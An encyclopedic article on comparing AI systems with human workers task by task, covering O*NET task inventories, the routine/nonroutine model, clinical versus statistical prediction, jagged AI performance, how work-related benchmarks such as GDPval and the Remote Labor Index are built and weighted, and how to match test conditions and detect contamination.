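# Testing AI against people, task by task: methods, results and what they say about jobs

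## Tasks, jobs and the idea of a direct comparison

Task-by-task comparison measures artificial intelligence (AI) against human workers. Researchers give people and an AI system the same piece of work, keep the conditions as equal as they can, and judge both results by the same standard. The method is older than the electronic computer. In the 1920s, a sociologist compared the forecasts of prison psychiatrists with those from a simple tally. The method has spread quickly since the arrival of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and economists now use the results in debates about which jobs AI will change.

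RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems in machine learning, is a typical modern example. Human experts and AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a problem step by step) tackled the same problems under time limits. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when the limit was two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when it was 32 hours. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) takes these figures from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, so they describe agents that newer models have since overtaken. They still illustrate the general difficulty that the winner can depend on a condition the experimenter chose, in this case the time limit.

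### Why researchers test tasks and not jobs

Researchers test AI against people on tasks, meaning units of work with a recognisable result, because a fair comparison needs a result to judge. For example, two people can each draft a contract clause and a third can compare the drafts, but nobody can score a lawyer's whole job in a short test. Researchers therefore treat a job as a bundle of tasks.

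The standard inventory of these bundles of tasks is O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of more than 900 occupations. Its *Task Statements* file has 18,838 entries, each tied to one occupation. A single bundle can contain very different tasks. In O\*NET's *Occupation keyword search*, legal work includes examining public records to establish ownership, supervising legal assistants, interviewing claimants and representing clients in proceedings. A task is core to its occupation if its relevance score is at least 67% and its mean importance rating is at least 3.0. All other tasks are supplemental.

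Economists were analysing work as a set of tasks well before chatbots. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) tried to explain why demand for college graduates rose as computers spread. They took what they called a "machine's-eye" view of work and asked which tasks a computer could perform. They defined a task as routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed instructions, and as nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down, as with driving through city traffic or reading a scrawled cheque. They also separated mental from manual tasks, which gave four groups, and predicted how computers would affect each one.

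| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic and interactive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service: computers replace much of the labour | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing: computers make workers more productive |
| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly: computers replace much of the labour | Cleaning, truck driving: little effect either way |

A short equation carries the economic argument:

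Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1

Q is output, L_R and L_N are the labour that goes into routine and nonroutine tasks, and C is computer capital. C and L_R are added in one bracket because the model treats computers and clerks as perfect substitutes on routine work. The wage for routine work therefore falls with the price of computing. Nonroutine labour multiplies the bracket, so each hour of it produces more as C grows, and workers who can switch to nonroutine tasks have a reason to do so.

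To test the model, Autor and his co-authors matched employment data for 1960 to 1998 with the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. This printed handbook first appeared in 1939 and, according to the National Academies, was later replaced by O\*NET. They scored each kind of task on a scale where 50 was the average for 1960. By 1998 nonroutine analytic work had risen to 58.7 and routine cognitive work had fallen to 44.4. Task shifts accounted for 60% of the estimated growth in relative demand for college-educated labour from 1970 to 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations whose names stayed the same, which a count of job titles would have missed.

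The model's method has held up better than its division between routine and nonroutine work. That division assumed that computers need explicit instructions, a constraint Autor and colleagues described as binding "at present". Modern AI systems learn from examples, so nobody has to write the rules down first. Diagnosis and legal writing, two of the tasks that looked safest from automation in the 2003 table, are now commonly used to test AI.

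Splitting jobs into tasks also leaves out some of what workers do. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, warn that focusing narrowly on tasks may overstate AI's effect on occupations, because it ignores what psychologists call contextual and adaptive performance, roughly how people support the work around them and cope when it changes. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) makes the related complaint that AI benchmarks cover the coordination and governance surrounding work inside organisations only unevenly. Both points limit what anyone can infer about a job from task results, but they don't make the results themselves wrong.

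### Three kinds of study, three questions

Studies of AI and work often appear side by side in the same news story although they measure different things.

One study design tests whether an AI could do a piece of work in a person's place by having each do the same task alone. OpenAI's GDPval is a well-known example. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, and professionals then graded the finished work without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced it. The graders rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than the human expert's in just under half of the comparisons, a share called the win-or-tie rate.

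Another design compares people who have AI with people who do not. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave participants writing tasks like those in their own jobs and let one group use ChatGPT. According to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025), the time taken fell by 0.8 standard deviations and quality rose by 0.4, where a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely people's results spread around the average. This design measures how much the tool helps a worker, but not whether the worker improves on what the tool would do alone. The worker can even make the result worse, since a person and an AI together often do worse than the stronger of the two alone, according to Margondai and colleagues. Most of the experiments behind that finding used simple classifiers that predate today's models, so it may not apply to current ones.

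The remaining design rates written descriptions of tasks, without anyone performing them. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) asked human raters and the language model GPT-4 to read O\*NET's task descriptions and judge whether access to such a model could halve the time each task takes. Schaal had AI models score some 19,000 of the descriptions for traits that should make work easy or hard to automate. The ratings are meant to show where in the whole economy AI might matter. Economists call the resulting scores exposure, and many forecasts about jobs use them. Ratings can cover every occupation at once, which no experiment has managed, but each score is an opinion about a sentence. Putka and colleagues found that 16 of the 19 core studies they reviewed drew on O\*NET data, and they caution against relying on expert judgment alone.

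A task can score high on one of these measures and low on another. For example, AI may halve the time a lawyer spends on a brief, yet write a brief that isn't fit to file when it works alone.

### Clinicians against formulas

The first large body of results comparing people with machines came from psychology, where the machine was usually an equation. In 1954 Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of about 20 studies that each compared forecasts professionals made by weighing the evidence in their heads with forecasts from a formula or a table. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes several of these studies.

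The oldest study, published by the sociologist Burgess in 1928, covered 3,000 prisoners paroled in Illinois. Burgess took 21 facts about each offender, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizeable fraction of cases undecided, while the count produced a forecast for every prisoner. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors forecast first-year grades from test scores, school records, personality inventories, an eight-page form and an interview. An equation using only an aptitude score and the high-school record was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

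Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock therapy produced the widest gap. Her 30-item scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve, while the psychiatric staff were right about 52% and 49%. Many of the items were psychiatrists' impressions. People still made the observations, and the scale's only task was to combine them into a forecast.

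Meehl found that the formula equalled or beat the professionals in every study but one. He scored that one for the clinicians, but it contained a statistical error and should have counted as a draw. Decades later Grove led a much larger meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies. His team collected English-language studies since the 1920s that forecast health or human behaviour by both formula and professional judgement and checked the forecasts against outcomes. They dropped studies in which the formula and the clinicians judged different people, and comparisons in which clinicians could skip hard cases but the formula could not. That left 136 studies with 617 comparisons. For each study the team took the median difference in accuracy, and they called a winner only when it was at least as large as the gap between hit rates of 50% and 60%.

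By that standard the formula won 64 studies, 64 were ties, and the clinicians won 8. Those eight had no obvious subject or type of clinician in common, and years of training or experience made little difference to the results. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report by Grove, Zald and colleagues published in 2000, put the average advantage of the mechanical methods at about 10%. How to read the ties depends partly on cost. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a clerk apply a formula, and on that view the formula is the better choice when the two methods are equally accurate.

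Clinicians could object that a study strips away information they normally use, such as the interview, the patient's manner and advice from colleagues. But in most of the 136 studies the clinicians had all the information the formula had and more, and in none did the formula have more, which answers much of the objection. Sarbin's counsellors, for example, had met their students. The objection still has some force where both sides worked from an identical file, because such a study tests who combines the given facts better, not who would have gathered better facts. It matters more in some recent contests. Margondai and colleagues describe a Microsoft study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and the rules barred them from using search engines or consulting colleagues.

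Another common reply was that good practitioners use both methods. Grove and Meehl thought this evaded the issue. If the equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the admissions committee predicts failure, the school still has to admit or reject the applicant. After sixty-six years of results in the formula's favour, most professionals still relied on their own judgement and had not been displaced. This is a reason to be cautious about predicting employment directly from test scores.

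### Moravec's paradox and the jagged frontier

The formulas nearly always won or tied because nearly every contest involved the same task, combining a few facts into a forecast. Across the full range of human work, the results vary much more and are hard to predict by intuition. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that reasoning, which people find hard, takes relatively little computation, while perception, which people find easy, takes a great deal. This contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, persists. The 2026 AI Index reports that robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks.

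Schaal offers an evolutionary explanation. Human ancestors had a very long time to perfect seeing and moving, so almost everyone does these things well and nobody thinks of them as achievements. Mathematics is recent and people differ widely at it, so it looks difficult. On this account, people judge how hard a task is by how much skill at it varies among people, which has no particular bearing on machines. The explanation is plausible but hard to test directly. Schaal uses it as one premise for his scores, along with others such as how much digital training data exists for a task.

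The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. It describes an uneven boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly, which does not follow how hard the tasks seem to people. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, popularised the related term "jagged intelligence" in 2024. *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) gives an example from the months after AI systems had solved five of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A software engineer told several leading chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, and they told him to walk.

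Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, measure how unevenly a model performs across tasks compared with people. People are uneven too, they point out, so a model is jagged only in relation to a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. For each task they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, capping extreme values. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, so it was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, or 1.02 standard deviations below. The spread of these values across tasks is the model's jaggedness index, which is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The mathematics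 average comes from an expert population, unlike the puzzle average, so the model's lead in mathematics would look larger against ordinary adults.

How hard people expect a task to be partly predicts how hard AI agents will find it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long, office-style computer tasks, compares the two. Of the tasks that people rated hard, 76.3% were also hard for the agents, compared with 57.4% of the medium tasks and 44.4% of the easy ones. Predictions based on human ratings would therefore be better than chance but still wrong about a large share of the easy tasks, many of which were hard for the agents because they required perception and interaction.

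The boundary also moves as models change, so a test result applies only to one model at one date. The next Gemini model scored 75% on the same visual puzzles, 0.47 standard deviations above the human average, while its predecessor had scored well below that average. The two-task jaggedness index fell from 1.50 to 0.91.

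## Choosing tasks that stand for real work

The economy contains far more tasks than anyone could test, so researchers test a sample and treat it as a stand-in for the rest. These samples can be badly lopsided. In *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, Zora Z. Wang and colleagues matched the examples in AI agent benchmarks with US labour statistics and found that the benchmarks mostly test software development, while most people do more varied work. High scores on those benchmarks are good evidence of skill at programming but weak evidence of skill at nursing or buying stock for a shop.

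To build a broader sample, researchers usually list the work that exists, filter out what they cannot test, write specific instances of what remains, and decide how much each instance counts in the final score. They lose something at every step, and the losses differ across four recent suites of tasks.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built the suite of the same name. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) survey that asked workers to rate AI answers to short written tasks from their own occupations. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents a set of projects, most of which freelancers had already done for pay. For Agents' Last Exam, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) gathered long computer projects that practitioners had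 completed at work.

| Suite | Starting list | After filtering | Final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | US economic sectors and their occupations | 9 sectors, 44 occupations | 1,320 tasks |
| MIT survey | 18,786 O\*NET tasks | 11,768 tasks | 6,648 tasks tested so far |
| Remote Labor Index | 64 freelance categories | 43 categories | 240 projects in 23 categories |
| Agents' Last Exam | US federal list of occupations | 55 digital fields | 1,490 task instances |

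### Listing the work

GDPval took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP) and chose the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each. Total wages are the number of workers times their average pay, so a large occupation can qualify even if its average pay is modest. Workers in the 44 occupations on the final list earn about $3 trillion a year in total. The test therefore leaves out smaller sectors and, within the nine it includes, occupations with lower total wages.

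Mertens and colleagues started from all 18,786 tasks in the O\*NET release they used, which let them reach nearly every occupation. Mazeika and colleagues decided against O\*NET because its categories describe the continuing duties of employees, and some of its activities, such as "Read materials to determine needed actions", are so general that almost any project would count as covering them. They used the 64 categories of Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Those categories suit self-contained projects better, but they don't describe the ongoing work of salaried staff.

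Sun and colleagues grouped occupations that use similar software and removed the sectors whose core work is not digital, which left 55 fields. They then checked other test suites against the same fields and found that GDPval covers 16 and the Remote Labor Index 14. Their own suite covers all 55, which is expected because they defined the fields themselves. It has at least one task in every field, but one task is not much to represent a whole field of work.

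### Filtering the list

The GDPval team had the language model GPT-4o label each O\*NET task as digital or not, and counted an occupation as mainly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its total task weight. A task's weight is the average of its O\*NET scores for relevance, importance and frequency, after dividing each by its maximum (100, 5 and 7). A task with top scores on all three has a weight of 1. A much rarer task with a relevance of 90, an importance of 4.5 and a frequency of 2 has a weight of (0.90 + 0.90 + 0.29) / 3, or about 0.70, so rarity lowers the weight only modestly. Up to 40% of an included occupation's task weight can therefore be non-digital work, which the test doesn't sample, although the results appear under the name of the whole occupation.

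The MIT survey used GPT-4 to estimate whether a language model could save at least 10% of the time each task takes, and kept the 11,768 tasks (62.6%) that met this threshold. Eloundou and colleagues used a much higher threshold of 50% for their exposure ratings, so the survey includes many tasks that are only partly written work.

The Remote Labor Index includes only work that one freelancer can finish remotely without talking to the client, and that an evaluator can judge on the spot in a web browser. These criteria excluded whole categories of work, such as tutoring, which requires talking to the client; search-engine optimisation, whose results take time to appear; and back-end software development, which evaluators cannot easily inspect in a browser.

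Sun and colleagues accepted only projects that resembled real practice, took an expert substantial time and produced something software could check against a reference or a precise rubric. They give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of a task to reject, because it has no objective check. Reproducing a particular existing game is acceptable, since a program can compare the two versions. This rule makes scoring easy and consistent, but it excludes the part of design work in which someone decides what to make.

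### Writing the instances

An O\*NET entry such as examining public records to establish ownership is too vague to give to a person or a machine, so somebody has to turn it into a specific assignment. For GDPval, professionals wrote the assignments from their own past work. Each consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product. The assignments went through an average of five human reviews each. The suite has at least 30 tasks for every occupation, but OpenAI's main results come from a published subset of 220, five per occupation. Those 220 involve 26 of O\*NET's 41 general work activities, but only 208 of the 1,470 more specific O\*NET tasks by the team's count, or 14%.

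GPT-5 wrote the instances for the MIT survey, six per task and about 150 words each. It also checked that each instance needed only a text answer and included all the information required to produce one. The researchers dropped 232 tasks for which it could not produce enough valid instances. Before rating any answers, workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation had to confirm that the instance was realistic and representative. The first wave of the survey, which ran until July 2026, covered 6,648 tasks. Workers chose their tasks from a list, so the survey may over-represent work that people do often or find easy to judge.

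Mazeika and colleagues bought most of their tasks. They collected 550 past projects from 358 freelancers at an average price of $41, and had 240 after several rounds of review and some additions from other sources. These are probably the most realistic tasks in the four suites, because clients had paid for most of the work. But the sample is biased toward successes, because every project needed a human deliverable that satisfied the brief, which excluded jobs that freelancers botched or abandoned. Agents' Last Exam has the same bias, since practitioners submit projects they have already finished.

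### What the suites leave out

Nearly all of this testing leaves out physical work, conversations with clients and colleagues, work that depends on unwritten knowledge, work whose results take months to appear, and work in proprietary software. People are still better than AI at much of this, so leaving it out could make AI look more capable than it is. The evidence for this effect varies by type of work.

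Leaving out physical work makes AI's score too high as a measure of whole occupations. In the MIT survey, the models produced answers that workers would accept without edits in 60% of cases. If every task that GPT-4 filtered out counted as a failure, and the untested tasks resembled the tested ones, the figure would fall to about 38% of all O\*NET tasks. This is a rough lower estimate, because newer models can probably help with some of the tasks that GPT-4 ruled out. The results by occupation show the same effect. Success was highest in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69%, and lowest in law, at 49.8%. This doesn't show that AI is closer to replacing mechanics than lawyers, because the survey tested only the written part of a mechanic's work, which is a small part of it.

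To test the effect of missing context, OpenAI cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out hints such as where in a file to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5's results got worse because it struggled to work out what it needed. Full prompts therefore help the model, but it is less clear how much they help it relative to a person. The experiment collected new work only from GPT-5, and a professional given the shorter prompts might also have done worse. Expert graders rated 89% of the original prompts as about as specific as real instructions, which suggests that the originals don't give far more detail than people get at work.

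There is less evidence about conversation. Agents struggled with the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* that needed interaction, so adding clients and colleagues to a test would probably lower the AI's score. None of the four suites includes them. The suites also leave out work whose results take months to appear, and it's hard to guess whether including it would favor people or AI.

Agents' Last Exam partly fills the gap on specialist software. Graphical programs are the main tool in 34% of its public tasks, but the agents often avoided them by writing scripts. Of the failures that Sun and colleagues classified for one agent, about three quarters came from a lack of specialist understanding or a poor choice of approach. The best agent they tested passed 24% of the tasks. That low score can't be attributed to the software alone, because the projects are also long and some were chosen for being hard.

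Other omissions put AI at a disadvantage. The Remote Labor Index leaves out back-end programming, although Mazeika and colleagues say software is one of the areas where models already do relatively well. GDPval's automatic screening flagged tasks that looked like five minutes' work as too simple, although models did best on its shortest tasks. Office workers do many five-minute tasks, so a test suite that discourages such tasks probably understates how much of the workday AI could take over.

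### Selecting tasks by difficulty

Benchmark builders like tasks that current models fail, because a test that every model passes cannot show progress. But this makes the score a poor estimate of how much work AI can do. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks drawn at random, and the builders keep only the 40 it failed. The model's score drops from 60% to zero, although its abilities haven't changed. A later model that passes 30 of those 40, and still passes the original 60, scores 75% on the new test and 90% on the old one. The bias is largest for the models used to select the tasks, since other models may fail different tasks.

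The Remote Labor Index slightly underrepresents work that AI already does well. It excludes content writing and related categories, partly because AI could already do many of the projects, but the bias is limited because individual projects in other categories were not removed for that reason. The MIT survey has the opposite bias, since its filter kept tasks where a language model looked useful. This difference is one reason models could satisfy workers on 60% of the MIT tasks, while the best agent in the 2025 Remote Labor Index study completed only 2.5% of its projects. Another reason is that the freelance projects are larger. The median project takes a person 11.5 hours and can involve video, 3D models or working software, while the median MIT task takes 2.75 hours and needs a text answer.

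Agents' Last Exam sorts its public tasks into three tiers, two of them based on difficulty. The Near-Term tier holds projects that current agents can partly complete, and the Last-Exam tier holds the hardest, which most agents fail entirely. The third tier, Full-Spectrum, includes at least one task from each of the 55 fields. OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 passed 38.1% of the Near-Term tier, 22.7% of Full-Spectrum and none of the Last-Exam tier. The Full-Spectrum figure is the most useful for questions about jobs, because that tier's tasks were chosen for breadth.

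Old tests tend to overstate what a model can do. Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers optimise for it, and its questions can leak into the data that models learn from. Scores climb towards 100% while performance on unfamiliar work lags behind. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a well-known set of command-line tasks, but 23.3% on the 105 tasks in Agents' Last Exam that run on Linux. The newer tasks are longer and harder, so the gap does not prove that the older test leaked. Even so, someone could quote either score as the agent's ability to do computer work.

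Keeping tasks secret reduces leakage. Mazeika and colleagues published only 10 of their 240 projects, and Sun and colleagues published 150 of 1,490 instances and plan to rotate the rest. But secrecy doesn't correct for difficulty. A better safeguard is to choose tasks before seeing how any model does on them, without dropping the easy ones afterward.

### Weighting the results

Most benchmarks give every task the same weight, which is simple, but workers don't spend equal time on each task. A bookkeeper might spend 5% of the week filing receipts, 10% sending invoices, 25% reconciling accounts and 60% sorting out clients' unusual cases. A machine that handles everything except the unusual cases can do 75% of the job by task count but only 40% by hours. A machine that handles only the unusual cases would score 25% by count and 60% by hours.

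In the Remote Labor Index, an agent's share of projects completed also differs from its share of their dollar value. Manus, the best agent in the 2025 study, completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991). Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1% of the projects, but Grok 4's were worth $858 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's $1,280. Weighting by dollar value has its own weakness, because a few large projects dominate the total. The average project cost $633 and the median $200, so an agent's score can depend heavily on whether it happens to complete one of the large ones.

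GDPval's headline number weights its 44 occupations equally, because each supplies five tasks to the graded subset regardless of how many people work in it. In the MIT survey, the weights depend on how many ratings each type of work received. Management tasks account for 6,510 of the 60,845 ratings, while farming, fishing and forestry account for 175. Neither number estimates the share of working hours that AI could cover. Weighting by hours would be better for that, but O\*NET's task ratings measure relevance, importance and frequency, so researchers would have to collect the hours themselves.

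Weighting every item equally also affects what developers work on. Koyejo and colleagues (2026) treat benchmarking as a principal-agent game, an economic model in which one party sets incentives for another. In this model, the harm from a badly weighted benchmark depends on how well each item matches what people value, how easily models can improve on it and how much scores on it vary. An unimportant item on which progress is easy can attract effort that would do more good elsewhere.

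### When a user's work differs from the test

Even a perfectly weighted national average would be wrong for most employers, because each has its own mix of tasks. According to *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, the loss from using an AI system at work exceeds the loss on the benchmark exactly when the organisation's most-used tasks are the ones the system handles worst.

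The arithmetic is short. Suppose a system makes errors on 10% of writing tasks and 40% of spreadsheet tasks, and a benchmark contains equal numbers of each. Its error rate on the benchmark is 25%. A consultancy whose work is 80% spreadsheets will see errors on 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% of its tasks, and a publisher whose work is 80% writing will see them on 16%. In general, if e_i is the error rate on tasks of type i, u_i is that type's share of the user's work and b_i is its share of the benchmark, then

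user's error rate − benchmark error rate = Σ (u_i − b_i) · e_i

The sum is positive when tasks with high error rates make up a larger share of the user's work than of the benchmark. The consultancy's share of spreadsheet work is 30 percentage points higher than the benchmark's, which adds 12 points to its error rate. Its share of writing is 30 points lower, which subtracts 3 and gives the difference of 9.

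The effect can go either way, since the consultancy loses and the publisher gains. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a reason to expect users to lose more often. Gans represents tasks as points on a line. An AI system has the right answers at scattered points and interpolates between them, so its errors are largest in the middle of long gaps. Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge walks 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

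If the known points are scattered at random with a density of λ per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ because long gaps take up more of the line. The expected squared error within a gap is one sixth of its length. A user's expected squared error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) calculated from the average gap. A better system has more known points, which lowers both errors but keeps their ratio at two. In this model, surprising failures can persist while benchmark scores improve.

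The doubling assumes that a benchmark in effect samples each gap once, while users' tasks fall evenly along the line. A benchmark that also sampled tasks evenly would match users' experience, and one built from tasks that models fail would oversample the gaps and make the system look worse than it is in use. Users can also learn where the gaps are. In Gans's model, someone who can tell which tasks are safe gets some value from the system even when relying on it for everything would do more harm than good.

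Gans recommends that AI providers publish scores by type of task, so that each organisation can apply its own weights. GDPval already reports results by sector and occupation, but each occupation has five graded tasks, so a single task makes up a fifth of its score.

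## Giving people and machines the same test

Giving people and a model the same questions doesn't make the test equal. People usually get instructions and some practice, and have an idea of what the experimenter wants, while a model may get only the question. But the answers may have been in the model's training data. Either difference can change which side scores higher, and researchers can't detect it from the scores alone.

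### Competence and performance

Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers did, because they compare adults with infants and people with animals. They rely on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows or could do in principle, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". A failure can therefore come from a missing ability or from something that kept the ability from showing.

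The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that researchers comparing people with machines had neglected the distinction between performance and competence. He gives two examples from psychology. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support, so they apparently expected things to fall. Chimpanzees don't have the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This was better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than a failure to speak would have been, because signing doesn't require a vocal tract.

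Firestone wants the same care in tests of machines, which sometimes means giving the machine a human limit. Image-recognition software can mistake a cat for a dog after changes to the picture too small for a person to see, which looks like a deep difference from human vision. But when one team designed changes to fool software that received pictures through a simulated human retina, the altered pictures also fooled people who saw them briefly.

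Researchers can also give people the machine's limits. Some software has to pick from a fixed list of labels, so even a meaningless pattern gets a label, such as "crossword puzzle". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such a list, the people's choices matched the software's more often than chance would predict. If neither people nor machines can sensibly take on the other's limits, Firestone recommends testing the same thing with different materials, as psychologists do when they reward rats with water and adults with money.

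These adjustments don't always help the machine. Nine image networks performed at or barely above chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Firestone could not explain the gap by eyesight, response options or the choice of materials, so he took it as a real difference.

### Nested sentences and unequal practice

A study of grammar shows how much the preparation can matter. Suppose a sentence begins "The actors that the boy behind the daughters" and the next word must be "interrupts" or "interrupt". "Interrupts" is correct because its subject is "boy", but the plural nouns on either side make "interrupt" tempting. Lakretz and colleagues had tested people and language models on nested sentences like this one, and the people did better. The models did worse than chance on the pattern in this example, which was the hardest.

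In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2024), the Google DeepMind researcher Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had completed 40 practice trials covering every type of sentence, with feedback after each answer, while the models had received no examples or instructions. Each approach was normal in its own field, but the difference made the comparison hard to interpret.

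Lampinen gave the test to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with and without a few correct example sentences before each question, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy." None of the examples followed the hardest pattern or shared vocabulary with the test. Without examples, Chinchilla chose the wrong verb in 91.8% of the hardest cases. Its error rate fell to 19.2% with two examples and 15.8% with eight, both lower than the trained people's rate.

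Two sentences are too few to teach a model English grammar, so Chinchilla probably had the ability already. Lampinen argues that such models learn to imitate everything on the internet, including careless forum posts and jokes about bad grammar, and that the examples signal that correct sentences should follow. He found support for this when eight examples without nesting also brought the error rate well below the human one. Adding another layer of nesting to the test raised Chinchilla's error rate to 38.7% on the hardest pattern, which was still lower than people's on the shallower version.

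He also re-examined the human data. When people first saw the hardest pattern after practice, they did not do clearly better than chance. Their errors seemed to decline with repetition, but the trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.063). Only 55 people finished the experiment, and each saw the pattern five times, so there is too little data to tell whether they were still learning during the test.

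The comparison still isn't perfectly matched, because the people read Italian and looked for errors in sentences, while the model read English and chose the next word. Chinchilla is also old, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. The study is useful for its method, because the same model went from scoring far below people to scoring above them when Lampinen changed only the text before the question. He recommends giving models examples whenever people get them, trying several sets of examples, and testing people on the actual task instead of assuming they would do well.

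### Conditions to match

It is hard to give both sides equal practice. In *Linear and Non-Linear Visual Feature Learning in Rat and Humans*, rats finished with higher scores than people on one of two visual tasks, although people had learned much faster. The experimenters attributed the rats' higher scores to the rule for ending the training. It let people stop once they performed above chance, so they had no reason to keep practising until they were nearly perfect.

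Instructions can also make a task harder. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe an experiment by Hu and Frank on whether models can tell "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence was better often gave worse results than checking which one it assigned a higher probability. The question required the model to judge grammar explicitly, a separate skill from using grammar correctly.

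RE-Bench gave people and agents the same number of hours, but an hour of human thought isn't obviously equivalent to an hour of computing. For many models, the closest thing to thinking time is the amount of intermediate reasoning they are allowed to write before answering. Millière and Rathkopf compare a short limit on this reasoning to making a student do a mathematics problem without pen and paper. The same model can fail a problem under a short limit and solve it under a longer one.

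Whether to allow tools depends on what the test is for. Language models once matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles such as working out what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. When Lewis and Mitchell rearranged the alphabet, the models did worse, and they concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions, which the models did badly without a programming tool. If the experimenter wants to measure analogy, this is a good reply and the model should have the tool. If the job involves counting and the employer can't supply the tool, the failure should count against the model.

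The Microsoft diagnosis study gave physicians a closed-book rule, which put them at a disadvantage because physicians normally look things up, while a model has already been trained on an enormous amount of published text.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the choice of model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the model's results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The single-attempt figure is comparable to the score of a person who had one try at each task. The higher figure is relevant to an employer who can easily tell which of four answers is right.

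The interface must also suit both people and machines. According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, researchers who compare species require every subject to be able to perceive the materials, handle the equipment and care about the task. An AI agent that has to click tiny buttons in a screenshot may fail for the same reason as an animal that can't grip a lever.

### Prior sight of the answers

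Contamination, the leakage of test questions or their answers into training data, is the condition that most often favours the machine. A person who has seen an exam paper beforehand has the same advantage, but experimenters can usually prevent that by writing new questions. With a model, they have to consider that it may have seen anything published before its training ended.

One check is to search the training data for the test sentences. Lampinen did this with Chinchilla's training text and found none. A looser search for sentences of the same general shape returned 181 matches. All 50 that he read began with a singular noun, unlike the hardest test sentences. Outside researchers can rarely do this, because companies seldom release their training data.

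Another check is to compare scores on old and new questions. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the older flaws in training, so it built a second version from flaws dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Some of the drop may be because the new flaws are harder to exploit. Still, the newer set is the better one for comparing Astra with human security specialists.

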